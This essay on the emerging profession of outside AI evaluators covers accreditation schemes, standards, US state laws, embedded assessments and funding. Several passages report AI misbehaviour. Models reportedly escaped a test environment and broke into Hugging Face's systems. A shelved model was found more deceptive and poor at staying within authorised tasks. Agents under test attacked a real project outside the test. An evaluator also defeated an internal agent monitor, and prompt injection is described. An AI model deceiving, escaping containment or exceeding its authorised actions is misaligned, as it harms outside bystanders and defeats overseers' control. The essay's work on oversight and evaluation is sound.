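AI evaluators already have a written standard, and one law will soon require the largest developers to hire them. Both came within four years of the first well-known outside test of a leading AI model, much faster than in penetration testing. But evaluators' authority depends heavily on what they evaluate. A firm that checks whether a bank's chatbot leaks customer data can now apply for accreditation, but no such scheme exists for organisations that check whether a new model could help somebody build a biological weapon, and the model's developer still decides how much they see.

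### Informal pilots

Before releasing GPT-4 in March 2023, OpenAI gave early access to a team at the Alignment Research Center, an American non-profit, which tested whether the model could gain power and resources on its own. The team later became METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research). It is the nearest thing to a first named practitioner in the outside evaluation of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. OpenAI counted the work as part of its red-teaming, so evaluators and red-teamers share a starting point.

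METR has acknowledged how little authority it had when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude. In a 2024 note, it wrote that nobody should consider it to have audited either model, and called the work "informal pilots of what an audit might involve". Its non-disclosure agreements gave it no right to tell anyone outside the companies what it found, and nobody formally expected its results to affect a release. OpenAI's safety document for GPT-4 recorded that the team could not fine-tune the model (train it further, for example to bring out hidden abilities) and never had the version OpenAI released.

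Governments then created their own evaluators. Britain founded an AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and later renamed it the AI Security Institute (UK AISI). The United States set up a counterpart, now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), within its standards agency. Taxpayers fund these institutes, so unlike coordinators, monitors and penetration testers, they don't depend on fees from the companies they check. But neither country gave its institute a legal right to see unreleased models, so the institutes still needed the developers' agreement.

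The table places evaluators of frontier models on the milestones used for the older occupations.

| Milestone | Evaluators of frontier models | Time since GPT-4's release |
|---|---|---|
| First named practitioner | METR's team, by March 2023 | None |
| First use requirement | European code of practice, July 2025, for companies that sign it | 2 years 4 months |
| First written standard | AEF-1, December 2025 | 2 years 9 months |
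| First accreditation or certification | None | Not applicable |
| First binding law | Illinois, July 2026, with audits from January 2028 | 3 years 4 months |
| First licence | None | Not applicable |

The order resembles that of intimacy coordination. The dates differ for other kinds of AI evaluator. Since July 2023, New York City has enforced a law that requires employers to commission an independent bias audit before using automated hiring tools. That requirement is two years older than the European code, but these auditors compare hiring rates between groups of applicants, which takes quite different skills from testing a frontier model.

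### Accreditation for security testers and certifiers

On 25 August 2026 CREST launched its promised accreditation for firms that test the security of AI systems. As Tarre (2026) reports in *CREST launches AI testing standard for cyber firms*, the assessment covers a firm's expertise, methods, quality controls and tools, and the evidence it uses to support its conclusions. Accredited firms must test the whole product around a model, including the databases it searches, the tools it can operate and the other systems that act on its output, because an attacker can exploit any of these. In a prompt injection, for example, the attacker hides instructions in a web page or document that the AI reads, and the AI follows them. Conventional penetration testers may never have encountered such attacks, as Compare the Cloud's *Testing the testers* notes.

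Applicants must hold CREST's ordinary penetration testing accreditation or apply for it at the same time. This requirement favours established security firms and suits the product they sell, but it would make little sense for a group of biologists who test whether a model gives dangerous laboratory advice. Sellers seem keen on CREST's AI schemes. When the separate accreditation for firms that use AI in their own services opened in July, more than 50 members had already started the process, according to Simpson. Tenders over the next year or two will show whether buyers are as keen.

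Singapore is taking a similar route. The Singapore Economic Development Board's *New Singapore scheme to certify firms that test and jailbreak AI systems* (2026) describes an AI Tester Accreditation Programme, which a minister announced on 18 May and planned to launch by the third quarter of the year. The programme is for companies that want to hire outsiders to jailbreak their products (get round the safeguards) before launch. The non-profit AI Verify Foundation, a subsidiary of a government agency, runs it. Red-teamers of ordinary AI products may therefore be the first AI evaluators to have a choice of accreditation schemes.

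A third scheme is based on ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from 2023 that describes how an organisation should manage its AI systems, for instance by giving named people responsibility for risks and reviewing those risks regularly. Certification bodies inspect organisations against it, and ISO/IEC 42006:2025 sets requirements for those bodies. Companies already use this well-tried structure for quality and information security. A certificate shows a customer that a developer has procedures and follows them. It doesn't mean that anyone has tested the developer's models, so a company could hold a valid certificate and still release a dangerous model if its procedures were poor at detecting the danger.

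### Standards for evaluating frontier models

The nearest equivalent for frontier evaluators is AEF-1. The AI Evaluator Forum, a network of independent evaluation organisations, published it in December 2025. Speakers at its launch in San Diego included people from METR, the biosecurity group SecureBio, the RAND Corporation and the non-profit research lab Transluce, according to the event notice, Transluce's *AI Evaluator Forum*. AEF-1's full title refers to "minimum operating conditions", and most of the document concerns the terms on which evaluators work.

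SecureBio, which helped to write the standard, has published the standard's main requirements and how it meets them. SecureBio asks developers for a model as close as possible to the version customers will use, and for another without safety filters or safety training, because a criminal may find a way round both. If a developer provides too little access, SecureBio says so in its public report. It sometimes charges a company for the cost of an assessment, but the terms never depend on the result. Developers see the report before publication and can ask SecureBio to remove confidential business information, but they can't remove unfavourable findings.

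These conditions address the weakness METR described in its early work. But evaluators wrote them for their own use, and a developer that offers worse terms breaks no rule. If that happens, the evaluator can refuse the job or accept it and disclose the restriction. SAG-AFTRA was in a stronger position when it wrote its protocols for intimacy coordinators, because it could raise its demands in the next contract negotiation.

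Governments have concentrated on methods. The British and American institutes belong to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members also include the European Union, Japan, Kenya and Singapore. In July 2026 the network issued *Best Practice*, guidance for outside evaluators on automated tests, in which software, often another language model, grades the answers. It advises evaluators to decide exactly what they want to measure before choosing a test, and to avoid tests on which every leading model already scores near the top. It also advises them to check whether the questions could have been in the model's training data, because a model that has seen the answers will look more capable than it is. Evaluators should try to draw out a model's best performance, since a badly worded question can hide an ability, and should check the automatic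 grader against human judgement.

The guidance leaves out red-teaming, tests of AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks with tools), studies of whether a model helps people do things they otherwise couldn't, tests of how likely a model is to misbehave, and the interpretation of results. Frontier evaluators spend much of their time on this work. The network chose to cover automated tests because new evaluators will probably run them first. That is sensible, but it leaves red-teamers still without an official international description of good work. According to UK AISI's record, an earlier discussion among the network's members left open how much evaluators should publish and how flexible their report templates should be.

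The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that the leading developers set up, also published a report on outside assessment in August 2025. Its members usually have an internal team assess first what a model can do and then whether the safeguards are good enough. Frontier Model Forum (2025) presents outsiders as a complement to both stages, to confirm findings or add expertise "where appropriate", and the developer judges when that is. In 2026, OpenAI published its own guidance on outside evaluations, including how to design tests that reflect real use and how to make findings reproducible. FDA also wrote the early guideline for clinical monitors, but it had the power to refuse to approve a drug, while OpenAI is one of the developers being evaluated.

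### Four levels of assurance

In January, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) published *Frontier AI Auditing*, which defines a full audit of a developer as rigorous verification of its safety and security claims by outsiders with deep, secure access to non-public information. Such an audit would cover deliberate misuse of a model, unintended behaviour, theft of models or data, and social effects such as addiction. Because audits differ in how much they can establish, the paper grades them on four AI Assurance Levels (AALs).

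At the lower levels, auditors rely mostly on what the company provides and can draw conclusions only about a particular system. If a developer claimed that its model refuses to help anyone make nerve gas, an AAL-1 auditor could test the copy the developer supplied, but would largely have to trust that customers get the same one. At AAL-2, auditors see more non-public information, depend less on the company's statements and examine risks across the whole company, including those from models that only its own staff use. AAL-3 would go further on each of these. At AAL-4, auditors could rule out any significant deception by the company. The Decoder reports that this would make the results strong enough to support an international treaty.

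The levels grade the audit rather than the model. An AAL-2 audit could show that a model is dangerous, and readers could trust that finding more than an AAL-1 audit's finding of no problem. Brundage and colleagues place the best current practice at AAL-1. They recommend that level as a baseline for all frontier AI and want the leading developers to reach AAL-2 soon. Nobody can yet perform an audit at the top two levels. Findings at any level should lapse when the assumptions behind them no longer hold, because developers change their models often.

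Many of the paper's authors work for organisations that would carry out or benefit from such audits, including METR and Apollo Research, which evaluates AI deception. Brundage also co-founded AVERI, a non-profit that promotes frontier auditing. The Decoder reports that AVERI had raised $7.5 million of its $13 million goal by its launch. AVERI's donors include employees of leading AI companies. The authors therefore have a stake in the idea, although they rate current practice at the bottom of their own scale.

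AVERI has since shown that an outsider can test an AI model while both sides keep their secrets. Evaluators want to hide their questions so that developers can't train on them, and developers want to hide the numerical weights that make up a model. In a test of Google's Gemini, both sides approved the software in advance, and then the encrypted questions and the weights went into a protected area of Google's computers. Only AVERI could decrypt and grade the answers. According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), AVERI then gave Google a confidential report, and neither published a safety score, so the public learned nothing new about Gemini's safety.

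### What the rules require

Developers' safety policies leave them wide discretion. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) quotes Anthropic and Google DeepMind as using outside evaluators "as appropriate" and OpenAI as doing so "when available and feasible". These phrases are weaker than the "best efforts" clause for intimacy coordinators, which a union can enforce.

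Laws and proposals vary much more, and only some of them oblige a developer to use anyone.

| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | What it means for outside evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | In use since 2025; companies choose whether to sign | Signatories must have independent outsiders evaluate their riskiest models, with exceptions |
| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Developers must disclose their use of outside evaluators but need not have any |
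| California SB 813 | Passed in September 2026 | The state approves verification bodies; no duty to use them |
| Illinois SB 315 | Signed in July 2026 | Independent audit every year from 2028 |
| US voluntary framework | Follows an executive order of June 2026 | Government tests models before release if developers take part |
| FRONTIER AI Act | Bill in Congress since July 2026 | Licensed bodies would assess the largest developers every six months |
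| Anthropic's draft bill | Leaked in October 2026; Anthropic is revising it | Evaluators would need no licence |

The European code is the oldest requirement to use outside evaluators for frontier models. Its signatories promise to "ensure that adequately qualified independent external evaluators conduct model evaluations". Signing is voluntary, but it is a recognised way to show compliance with the EU's AI Act, which is law. The exceptions are generous. A company may skip the outside evaluation if its model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if it searched early and found no qualified evaluator, in which case it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it assesses the risk. Studios negotiated an exception like the second for intimacy coordinators, and qualified people were in short supply in both fields. The code also calls for "appropriate" access for evaluators but does not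 define it.

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework that covers their use of outside assessors. They must also report how far those assessors took part in checking each new model, though a developer can comply by reporting that none did. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) notes that neither this law nor New York's similar RAISE Act requires an audit.

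Illinois went further by requiring independent audits. From 2028, developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations must retain an independent auditor every year. According to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), the auditor must have technical expertise in the safety of frontier models, report whether the company has substantially complied with the act, and explain each failure. The company then has 30 days to publish a redacted copy and send the report to the state's emergency agency and attorney general. The penalty for failing to have the audit is up to $1 million the first time and $3 million after that. For the smallest company the law covers, $1 million is about 0.2% of a year's revenue. Dougherty (2026) reports legislators' estimate that Illinois, California and New York make up about 40% of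 the American AI market, so a large developer is unlikely to avoid the law by leaving the state.

The auditor checks compliance with the act, which largely means checking that the developer follows the safety framework it wrote for itself. A developer could therefore pass more easily with a modest framework than with an ambitious one. The law also requires auditors to follow generally accepted auditing standards, which don't yet exist for frontier models, and the state has no list of approved auditors. FDA's rule on clinical monitors similarly began with a firm duty and almost no definition of competence.

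California's SB 813 lets a state agency approve "independent verification organisations", expert bodies that check AI systems against set criteria, but doesn't require developers to use them. Illinois does require auditors, though it has no approved list. A companion California law, AB 1405, requires AI auditors to register with the state by 2029. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) describes the California laws and other American measures. Connecticut has a pilot with up to five approved bodies, and companies that pass gain some help with evidence if they are sued. Virginia is studying whether the idea would work. Two federal proposals would license the verifiers, but one is only a discussion draft and the other hasn't passed.

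The federal government's formal arrangement with AI companies is voluntary, but it has also used compulsion. A June 2026 executive order called for a framework that gives the government access to top models up to 30 days before release, and disclaimed any licensing requirement. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, criticised reported plans to keep the covered companies, the test criteria and the "trusted partners" secret. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) recounts how the Commerce Department used export controls on 12 June to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models until 1 July. American officials can evidently force a model's withdrawal, but the evaluators behind such a decision have no published standard, and outsiders can't tell how much their findings counted.

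Anthropic has drafted a federal bill, which Politico published on 16 October after obtaining a confidential copy. Under the bill, the government could act only if it found an "imminent catastrophic risk", which Kalkar and colleagues summarise as an AI-enabled biological weapon, cyberattack or loss of control that could kill at least 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage. The government would have to prove this to a court, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), and the bill would override some state laws. Anthropic has said it will rewrite the wording on state laws. Under the draft, an evaluator's finding of a serious but slower danger could not lead to a government order.

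### Evaluators inside the laboratories

Most outside evaluators test a model through an online connection, much as a customer would, and don't see how the developer uses the model internally. Developers now give AI agents a growing share of their own research and engineering, so some of the risk arises before any release. An "embedded assessment" puts evaluators in the developer's offices, with access to systems, documents and staff similar to what an employee has. Bank examiners and nuclear inspectors already work this way.

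Charnock and colleagues describe the first two attempts. In March 2026 one METR employee spent three weeks at Anthropic trying to defeat part of the system that monitors its internal AI agents, and found several weaknesses the company hadn't known about. In July and August, METR and Redwood Research, another non-profit, spent six days at OpenAI investigating how its models had escaped their test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The evaluators could not query the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data. They had so much material to review that they had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

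Evaluators had better access in the Anthropic pilot, but on a narrow subject that the company had agreed to. The evaluators at OpenAI were examining an urgent subject and saw less of what they needed. Clients of penetration testers often narrow awkward tests too, although OpenAI may have had little time to arrange the visit.

In September, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced that the company was "unilaterally committing" to embedded evaluators, and OpenAI's Sam Altman followed. In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) called for a law that would, among other things, require outside testing and evaluators inside the laboratories, and let the government block risky training. Until such a law passes, the companies can withdraw their pledges, just as HBO could have dropped its rule on coordinators.

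Anthropic chose Accenture, a consulting firm, to set up an embedded evaluation practice. Accenture also helps clients adopt Anthropic's models, so it has commercial reasons to stay on good terms with the company it will check. Kalkar and colleagues report early disputes over what embedded evaluators may publish, and find Anthropic's offer of "enough access to meaningfully evaluate risks" too vague. They belong to organisations that want a larger role for independent evaluators, but their criticism of this wording is fair, because Anthropic would decide what "enough" means.

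### A small occupation without agreed skills

The rules assume that qualified evaluators exist, but evidence about who they are is limited. *Going pro?*, by Groves and colleagues, draws on interviews with 15 people who audit or evaluate AI, write standards, or train and certify others. The interviewees broadly agreed that the job is to check claims about an AI system's performance and risks, and that it takes technical and legal knowledge and experience managing risk. They disagreed about how much of each a practitioner needs.

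The interviewees also disagreed about formal recognition. Many wanted technical standards for consistency, but some had found that a standard can narrow an assessment to whatever it lists. Discussion of certification was mostly cautious. Interviewees could not agree on who should award certificates, and some feared that certificates wouldn't make practice more consistent or effective. Penetration testers told the Lancaster researchers something similar about formal standards, although they trusted their existing examiners more.

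Groves and colleagues recommend certificates in separate tracks, because auditing credit scoring requires different knowledge from testing a social media algorithm. They found that regulation and market demand would probably drive the occupation's development. The study can't show how common these views are, because it interviewed only 15 people, most of them already committed to the field. It came out in July 2025, before any American state had passed an audit law for frontier developers.

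The British government also took a gradual approach in its *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* of September 2025. It planned to bring interested organisations together to draft a voluntary code of ethics and a skills framework, possibly followed later by certification or registration of individuals, and promised an £11 million fund for new assurance methods. Most of the occupations Wilensky studied wrote their code of ethics last, but British AI evaluators may get one before they have an examination or a legal duty that brings them clients.

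Few people can evaluate frontier models, and some of them work for developers. Kalkar and colleagues cite research by the Center for Democracy & Technology on the social ties between evaluators and developers, who often share ideas about which AI risks matter. These ties help evaluators understand a laboratory quickly, but may also make some dangers easier to overlook. Few AI evaluators come from as far outside the industry as the intimacy coordinators who came from the theatre.

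*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) reviews studies showing that developers choose who gets access to their models and in what form, and that people who probe models without permission risk losing their accounts or facing legal threats. Security researchers without a contract face the same legal risk. The paper's survey of the field also finds that people from poorer countries seldom act as evaluators.

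### When evaluators object

By 2026 METR could disagree with a developer in public. In February, Anthropic argued in a risk report that there was very little risk of catastrophe from its models automating research and development. Anthropic gave METR non-public material for a review, and METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. This was a large change from METR's first work, when it could not disclose anything. Anthropic had no duty to act on the finding, which concerns the quality of its argument and doesn't mean that METR thought the risk was high.

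The clearest case of evaluators stopping a release happened inside OpenAI. The company had planned to launch a model called GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but shelved it, Reuters reported on 28 September in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. Saachi Jain, who leads safety at OpenAI, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to authorised tasks.

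OpenAI's testers got a result that no monitor or coordinator could have ordered, at a real commercial cost. But OpenAI wrote the standard, ran the tests and made the decision, so the case shows what internal evaluators can achieve when management agrees with them. Outsiders can't count how often management overruled similar warnings, because companies have little reason to announce it. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter *AI #195* (2026), so the delay was short, though nobody could have been sure of that in September.

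Evaluators can also cause harm. In July 2026 UK AISI tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 with internet access and its cyber safeguards switched off, and the model acted against a real software project whose maintainers had no part in the test. The institute says no harm resulted. It published an account in October, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, and Anthropic published a separate assessment. Switching off safeguards is normal in this work because evaluators want to learn what a model can do without them, but also giving the model internet access meant that an error in the test could affect people outside it.

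A penetration tester would have needed the project owner's permission. Evaluators have no written scope like the tester's unless they choose to write one. The AEF-1 requirements that SecureBio describes mostly cover independence, access and disclosure, and include little on how to keep a model contained during a test. Evaluators criticise developers for investigating their own mistakes, and UK AISI, a government institute, did the same, although it published the findings.

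Developers have begun to fill this gap. According to Kelly, who writes for the software company Waxell, Anthropic started asking the organisations that test its models to meet security requirements after incidents in a testing partner's infrastructure. The requirements seem reasonable, since an evaluator that can't contain a dangerous model shouldn't get access to one. But they also give developers another reason to refuse an evaluator access, and no outside body yet exists to judge whether a refusal is really about security.

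## Which lessons carry over to AI evaluation

AI evaluators mostly work on terms that developers set. The older occupations suggest five ways to change that: put a legal duty on the developer, find a buyer or contract that can require the role, accredit evaluators early, secure their access and legal position, and stop developers from paying them directly. But each precedent comes from an industry with more clients, slower technology or a regulator that could refuse approval.

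### A duty on the developer or a licence for the evaluator

FDA made sponsors responsible for monitoring without ever licensing monitors, while Singapore licensed penetration testers without obliging anyone to hire them.

The FDA's approach suits AI better than licensing evaluators would. The developer decides whether to release a model, knows most about it and can afford to have it tested. To license evaluators, an agency would have to define competence, which evaluators themselves disagree about, and the licence would shrink a tiny workforce. Brundage and colleagues estimated in January that specialised non-profits and government institutes employed only a few hundred people to work on frontier models. METR had between 21 and 50 staff and Apollo Research perhaps 15 to 20. If an agency required enough experience for the licence to mean anything, only a handful of organisations would qualify,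 and most of them already work closely with developers.

Illinois has chosen this order, requiring audits from 2028 without a list of approved auditors. But under FDA's rule, a sponsor whose trials were badly monitored could lose approval for its drug, whereas under the Illinois law, an AI developer with a poor auditor risks a fine that is small relative to its revenue. German companies in a similar position appointed whoever was available as data protection officer. Even FDA's requirement achieved little for about ten years, until inspectors began asking what monitors had done.

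Supporters of the duty on developers can answer that legislators could strengthen it later. Illinois already requires developers to send the audit report to the attorney general, who would therefore have evidence against a company that picked a lenient auditor and then had a serious accident. A legislature could add the power to delay a release when the audit is missing or clearly inadequate. It would be much harder to turn a licence for evaluators into a duty on developers.

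The best argument for licensing some evaluators now is that their tests can endanger people outside them. In July, AI agents that UK AISI was testing acted against real people outside the test, and the institute paused its riskiest cyber evaluations. UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that, before resuming most of them, the institute tightened control of internet access, began monitoring tests as they run, and reassessed how it designs them. A private firm running the same model with its safeguards off might not do as much. A narrow licence for that work, like a laboratory's permit to handle dangerous germs, would protect bystanders without requiring regulators to decide who is a good evaluator.

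### Who could require evaluators

HBO could require intimacy coordinators because it controlled its own productions, and the card companies could require penetration tests because shops needed to take cards. Governments, insurers, large customers and AI company staff all have some similar power over developers.

Brundage and colleagues want governments to require audits before they buy AI for high-stakes work such as health and defence. Britain's CHECK scheme had little power to enforce its use, yet its list of approved firms shaped the whole market for penetration tests. But a purchasing rule doesn't affect a laboratory that sells nothing to governments, and some, such as the start-up Safe Superintelligence, have put little emphasis on selling anything. The European Union has a stronger position, because companies that sell general-purpose models there must comply with its AI Act, but Meta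 and the Chinese developers had not signed the EU's code of practice when Brundage and colleagues wrote.

Koivula and Tlaie (2025) would like insurers to offer AI developers much lower premiums for credible outside tests. Their paper, *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, recounts an attractive precedent. In 1865 a steam boiler exploded at a German brewery, killing one person and injuring several, and more than 20 entrepreneurs founded an association to inspect and insure boilers. It became the first of the TÜV inspection bodies, which now check cars and medical devices.

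Boilers are easier to insure than frontier models, though. They exploded one at a time and often enough for insurers to learn what made them dangerous. An insurer can't price a disaster that has never happened and might affect many of its customers at once. Some insurers have begun excluding AI harms from their policies. Brundage and colleagues think insurance suits the everyday risks of using AI systems better than the uncertain risks of developing frontier models. Insurers might therefore create plenty of work for firms that test a bank's chatbot, but little for firms that test whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon.

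Large customers have a similar limitation. A bank that spends millions on a model can ask to see an audit, but it will care most about leaks, errors and outages that could hurt it. It also has only a few leading models to choose from, so its threat to go elsewhere is weak.

An AI researcher who demanded outside evaluation would be the nearest equivalent to Emily Meade on *The Deuce*. A laboratory may find a leading researcher as hard to replace as a television star. But Meade wanted protection for herself, while the researcher would be seeking it for strangers and may own shares that would lose value if an evaluator delayed a product. AI researchers also have no industry-wide union that could turn one company's concession into a contract clause, as SAG-AFTRA did for actors. Staff pressure could still win a company policy, which is how intimacy coordination began on screen.

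The people most at risk from a dangerous model are members of the public, who take no part in these negotiations. Trial participants weren't represented either, and after thalidomide the government acted for them. Governments are therefore the most likely source of a lasting requirement. Meanwhile, insurers and customers could help evaluators build up a workforce. This matters because, as Brundage and colleagues point out, demanding more audits than the field can supply encourages auditors to cut corners.

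### Accreditation and its critics

CHECK began accrediting penetration testing firms five years before the card companies required tests, so buyers already had a list of accredited firms when demand rose. Buyers of AI evaluations need similar help choosing evaluators. At a 2024 workshop, Lama Ahmad, who led red-teaming at OpenAI, said there was no clear framework for deciding which outside evaluators to trust or in which areas, according to Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024).

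Some advocates of professionalisation think that most of the necessary profession already exists. *We Already Have a Framework for AI Assurance* (Brown, 2026) points to ISAE 3000, an international standard for auditors who examine something other than past financial accounts. An independent practitioner compares a claim with stated criteria, gathers evidence and gives an opinion that other people can rely on. The claim has to be specific enough to check, such as that a hiring system selects men and women at rates within an agreed tolerance, rather than that it "is fair". Brown argues that AI evaluators who write their own rules on independence and reporting waste time and will probably end up with weaker rules.

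Brown runs an audit firm that also certifies auditors, so a larger audit profession would be good for its business. But a real example supports the argument. The EU used ISAE 3000 for the audits that its Digital Services Act requires of very large online platforms. Brown reports that auditors did well on procedural questions, such as whether a platform had a process for managing risk. However, there were few agreed criteria for judging how the algorithms behaved, and each firm made up its own.

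That experience also supports people who think accreditation is premature. An accredited firm could be independent, keep perfect records and still answer the wrong question. Clinical trials show how a weak method can take hold: companies checked every data entry for years although no regulator required it. Developers might also train their models to do well on whatever tests the accredited firms use. Canada's industry department, ISED, similarly warns in *What information should AI evaluators share?* that overly rigid approaches to reporting could encourage gaming or limit innovation.

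Tests also become outdated quickly. METR expanded its set of software tasks in January 2026, but its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described even the expanded set as nearly saturated, meaning that the best models could already do most of the tasks. An examination for evaluators based on those tasks would have been outdated before the first candidates took it.

Others worry that accreditation would go mainly to large firms. A consultancy with thousands of staff can spread the fees and paperwork over many contracts, while a group of a dozen biologists can't. The Big Four accounting firms took part in the early platform audits, and Anthropic picked Accenture for its embedded evaluations. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that Brown quotes, wants a field that is "plural rather than in the hands of a few consultancies". Brundage and colleagues suggest that large firms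 could subcontract to specialists, which would give small groups work but leave the large firm in charge of the client. Audit rules can also favour large AI developers, because a start-up that can't afford an audit might never launch its product. Illinois avoids this by applying its rules only to the largest companies.

Critics of large firms tend to overlook that a consultancy can afford to lose a client, while a non-profit with 20 staff and two or three developers to work with may not.

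The best compromise is probably to accredit evaluators' conduct now without prescribing their methods. Standards for independence, security, disclosure of restrictions and the handling of complaints don't depend on which model an evaluator is testing. Brundage and colleagues propose tiers of accreditation, with endorsements for specialities such as biosecurity, and would let people without accreditation do limited technical work on audits. They also suggest measuring whether different auditors reach the same conclusion from the same evidence, information that buyers of penetration tests never had.

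Someone also has to be able to withdraw accreditation. Brundage and colleagues want a body modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which oversees the auditors of companies listed in the United States. They would give people from outside the AI and auditing industries significant representation on the new body's board. CREST illustrates the need for outside representation, because its council consists largely of people from security companies.

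### Access and the right to publish

HBO first required intimacy coordinators seven years before they won a contractual right to watch the scenes they oversaw. AI evaluators would do better to settle what access they get before any law requires developers to hire them, because a developer can comply with such a law and still show its evaluators very little.

METR's recent work shows how much developers will concede voluntarily. For the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including raw reasoning. METR stated that the companies made no redactions that mattered to its conclusions, other than those noted in the report.

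METR's next high-access project, a study of how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, went less well on this point. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk and describe what was missing, which is far more than it could do in 2023. But readers can't check the reasoning and have to trust METR.

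Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". This concern is reasonable, since a less careful competitor might well use such details. Evaluators also hold sensitive information, such as test questions and ways around a model's safeguards. ISED's approach is to give different audiences different amounts of detail, so that a government body could see sensitive material that the public could not. Drug trials already work this way, since FDA inspectors can read records that a sponsor never publishes. The approach would depend on the government body having enough expertise to use what it saw.

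### Safe harbours

In AI evaluation, a safe harbour is a promise not to sue or ban people who test a system in good faith. Software security already has versions of this in companies' published policies and the US Justice Department's 2022 policy for prosecutors.

At the 2024 workshop, several speakers wanted similar protection for AI. Nicholas Carlini of Google DeepMind, who started out as a penetration tester, said penetration testing has rules on whom to tell about a flaw and when, but AI researchers more or less write a paper and put it online. If many other companies have built products on the flawed model, it isn't obvious whom to tell first. Harley Geiger of the Hacking Policy Council noted that legal protections cover security tests but not tests for bias, discrimination or harmful output. So a researcher who finds a way to steal a chatbot's data may have more legal protection than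 one who shows that it gives racist answers.

The speakers disagreed about how closely testing AI resembles testing other software. Casey Ellis, who founded the security company Bugcrowd, thought finding weaknesses in the two was very similar. Rumman Chowdhury, who ran the non-profit Humane Intelligence, stressed that AI systems behave probabilistically, so it is hard to pin down either the harm or its cause. Both could be right, because a tester may find a harmful answer quickly while the developer can't work out what to repair.

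For AI researchers, losing an account can matter more than being sued. Most of them need an account with the developer, whose terms forbid attempts to get dangerous output, and a good-faith test looks just like an attack. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose protecting testers from account suspension as well as legal action. In return, testers would have to follow disclosed rules, report their findings responsibly, and not take or misuse sensitive information. In a dispute, they would have to show that they had met these conditions. Developers could write these protections and conditions into their own terms now, without waiting for a law.

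Auditors under contract also need some legal protection. A small non-profit might turn down work on the riskiest models for fear that a developer would sue it if a bad report lowered the developer's share price. But broad protection could create what Brundage and colleagues call a liability gap. If the law excused the auditor for an honest mistake and excused the developer because an auditor had approved the model, nobody would compensate the people the model hurt.

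A developer's promise also can't waive the rights of a stranger whose computer a model attacks during a test, as happened with UK AISI's agents. The Coalfire testers arrested in Iowa ran into a similar limit on what their client could authorise. This is a reason to make containment one of the conditions of protection, but a poor reason to refuse protection to the far larger number of people who only type questions into a chatbot.

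### Who pays

In all five of the older roles, companies paid for their own checks, which led to tick-box penetration tests and data protection officers who did nothing. Koivula and Tlaie add the example of the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, which ignored signs of fraud at Enron while auditing its accounts and earning millions from it in consulting fees.

They propose that the leading AI companies pay into a common fund, each contributing perhaps 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. A company that spent $20 billion would pay $10 million, and one that spent $100 billion would pay $50 million. Two companies paying $50 million each would provide more than the £66 million a year that UK AISI receives. An independent non-profit would run the fund, choose and pay the evaluators, rotate them after a set period, and give them a protected way to report interference.

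The proposal would make it hard for a developer to shop around for a friendly evaluator. But evaluators depend on developers for more than payment. Brundage and colleagues point out that evaluators need to stay on good terms with developers to see future models, which puts subtle pressure on them to soften their findings. Even if a fund assigned a financially independent evaluator, the developer could still provide only a weak version of the model and two days to test it.

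To fix this, companies joining the fund would have to agree to admit whoever it sends and give them a standard level of access. The fund would then resemble a small regulator, and a company that disliked its choices might stop paying. A compulsory levy would prevent that. Brundage and colleagues list levies among several alternatives, along with payment by insurers, regulators or business customers, but they don't recommend any of them yet because there is so little evidence on which works best.

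Taxpayers could also pay, as they do for UK AISI. Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues argue in *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* that government institutes suit work that needs classified information and independence from companies, but are expensive and unlikely to help private evaluators grow. They cite a review of nine auditing regimes in other industries, which found that public bodies tend to do more of the judging where the risks are high and the information is sensitive. If AI evaluation followed that pattern, governments would test models for biological weapons risks, and a pooled fund could cover most other evaluations.

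A fund would not remove evaluators' personal ties to AI companies. Some evaluators used to work at these companies and still hold shares in them, and others may hope for a job there. Brundage and colleagues favour a cooling-off period between working for an AI company and working as an evaluator. The field has only a few hundred specialists, so a strict rule would exclude many of the best people.

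Evaluators also need access more urgently than independent funding. Letting clients choose and pay the practitioner probably helped the older occupations get started, and developers might not invite an evaluator who insists on independent funding while evaluation is still voluntary.

### A handful of companies control access

A penetration tester who offends one client can look for work with thousands of others. Only a few companies build frontier models, and each decides who sees its models before release, so an evaluator who loses the trust of two or three of them may have no unreleased models left to evaluate. FDA inspectors had the opposite difficulty of covering clinical investigators scattered across the country, but no single investigator could shut them out of the whole field.

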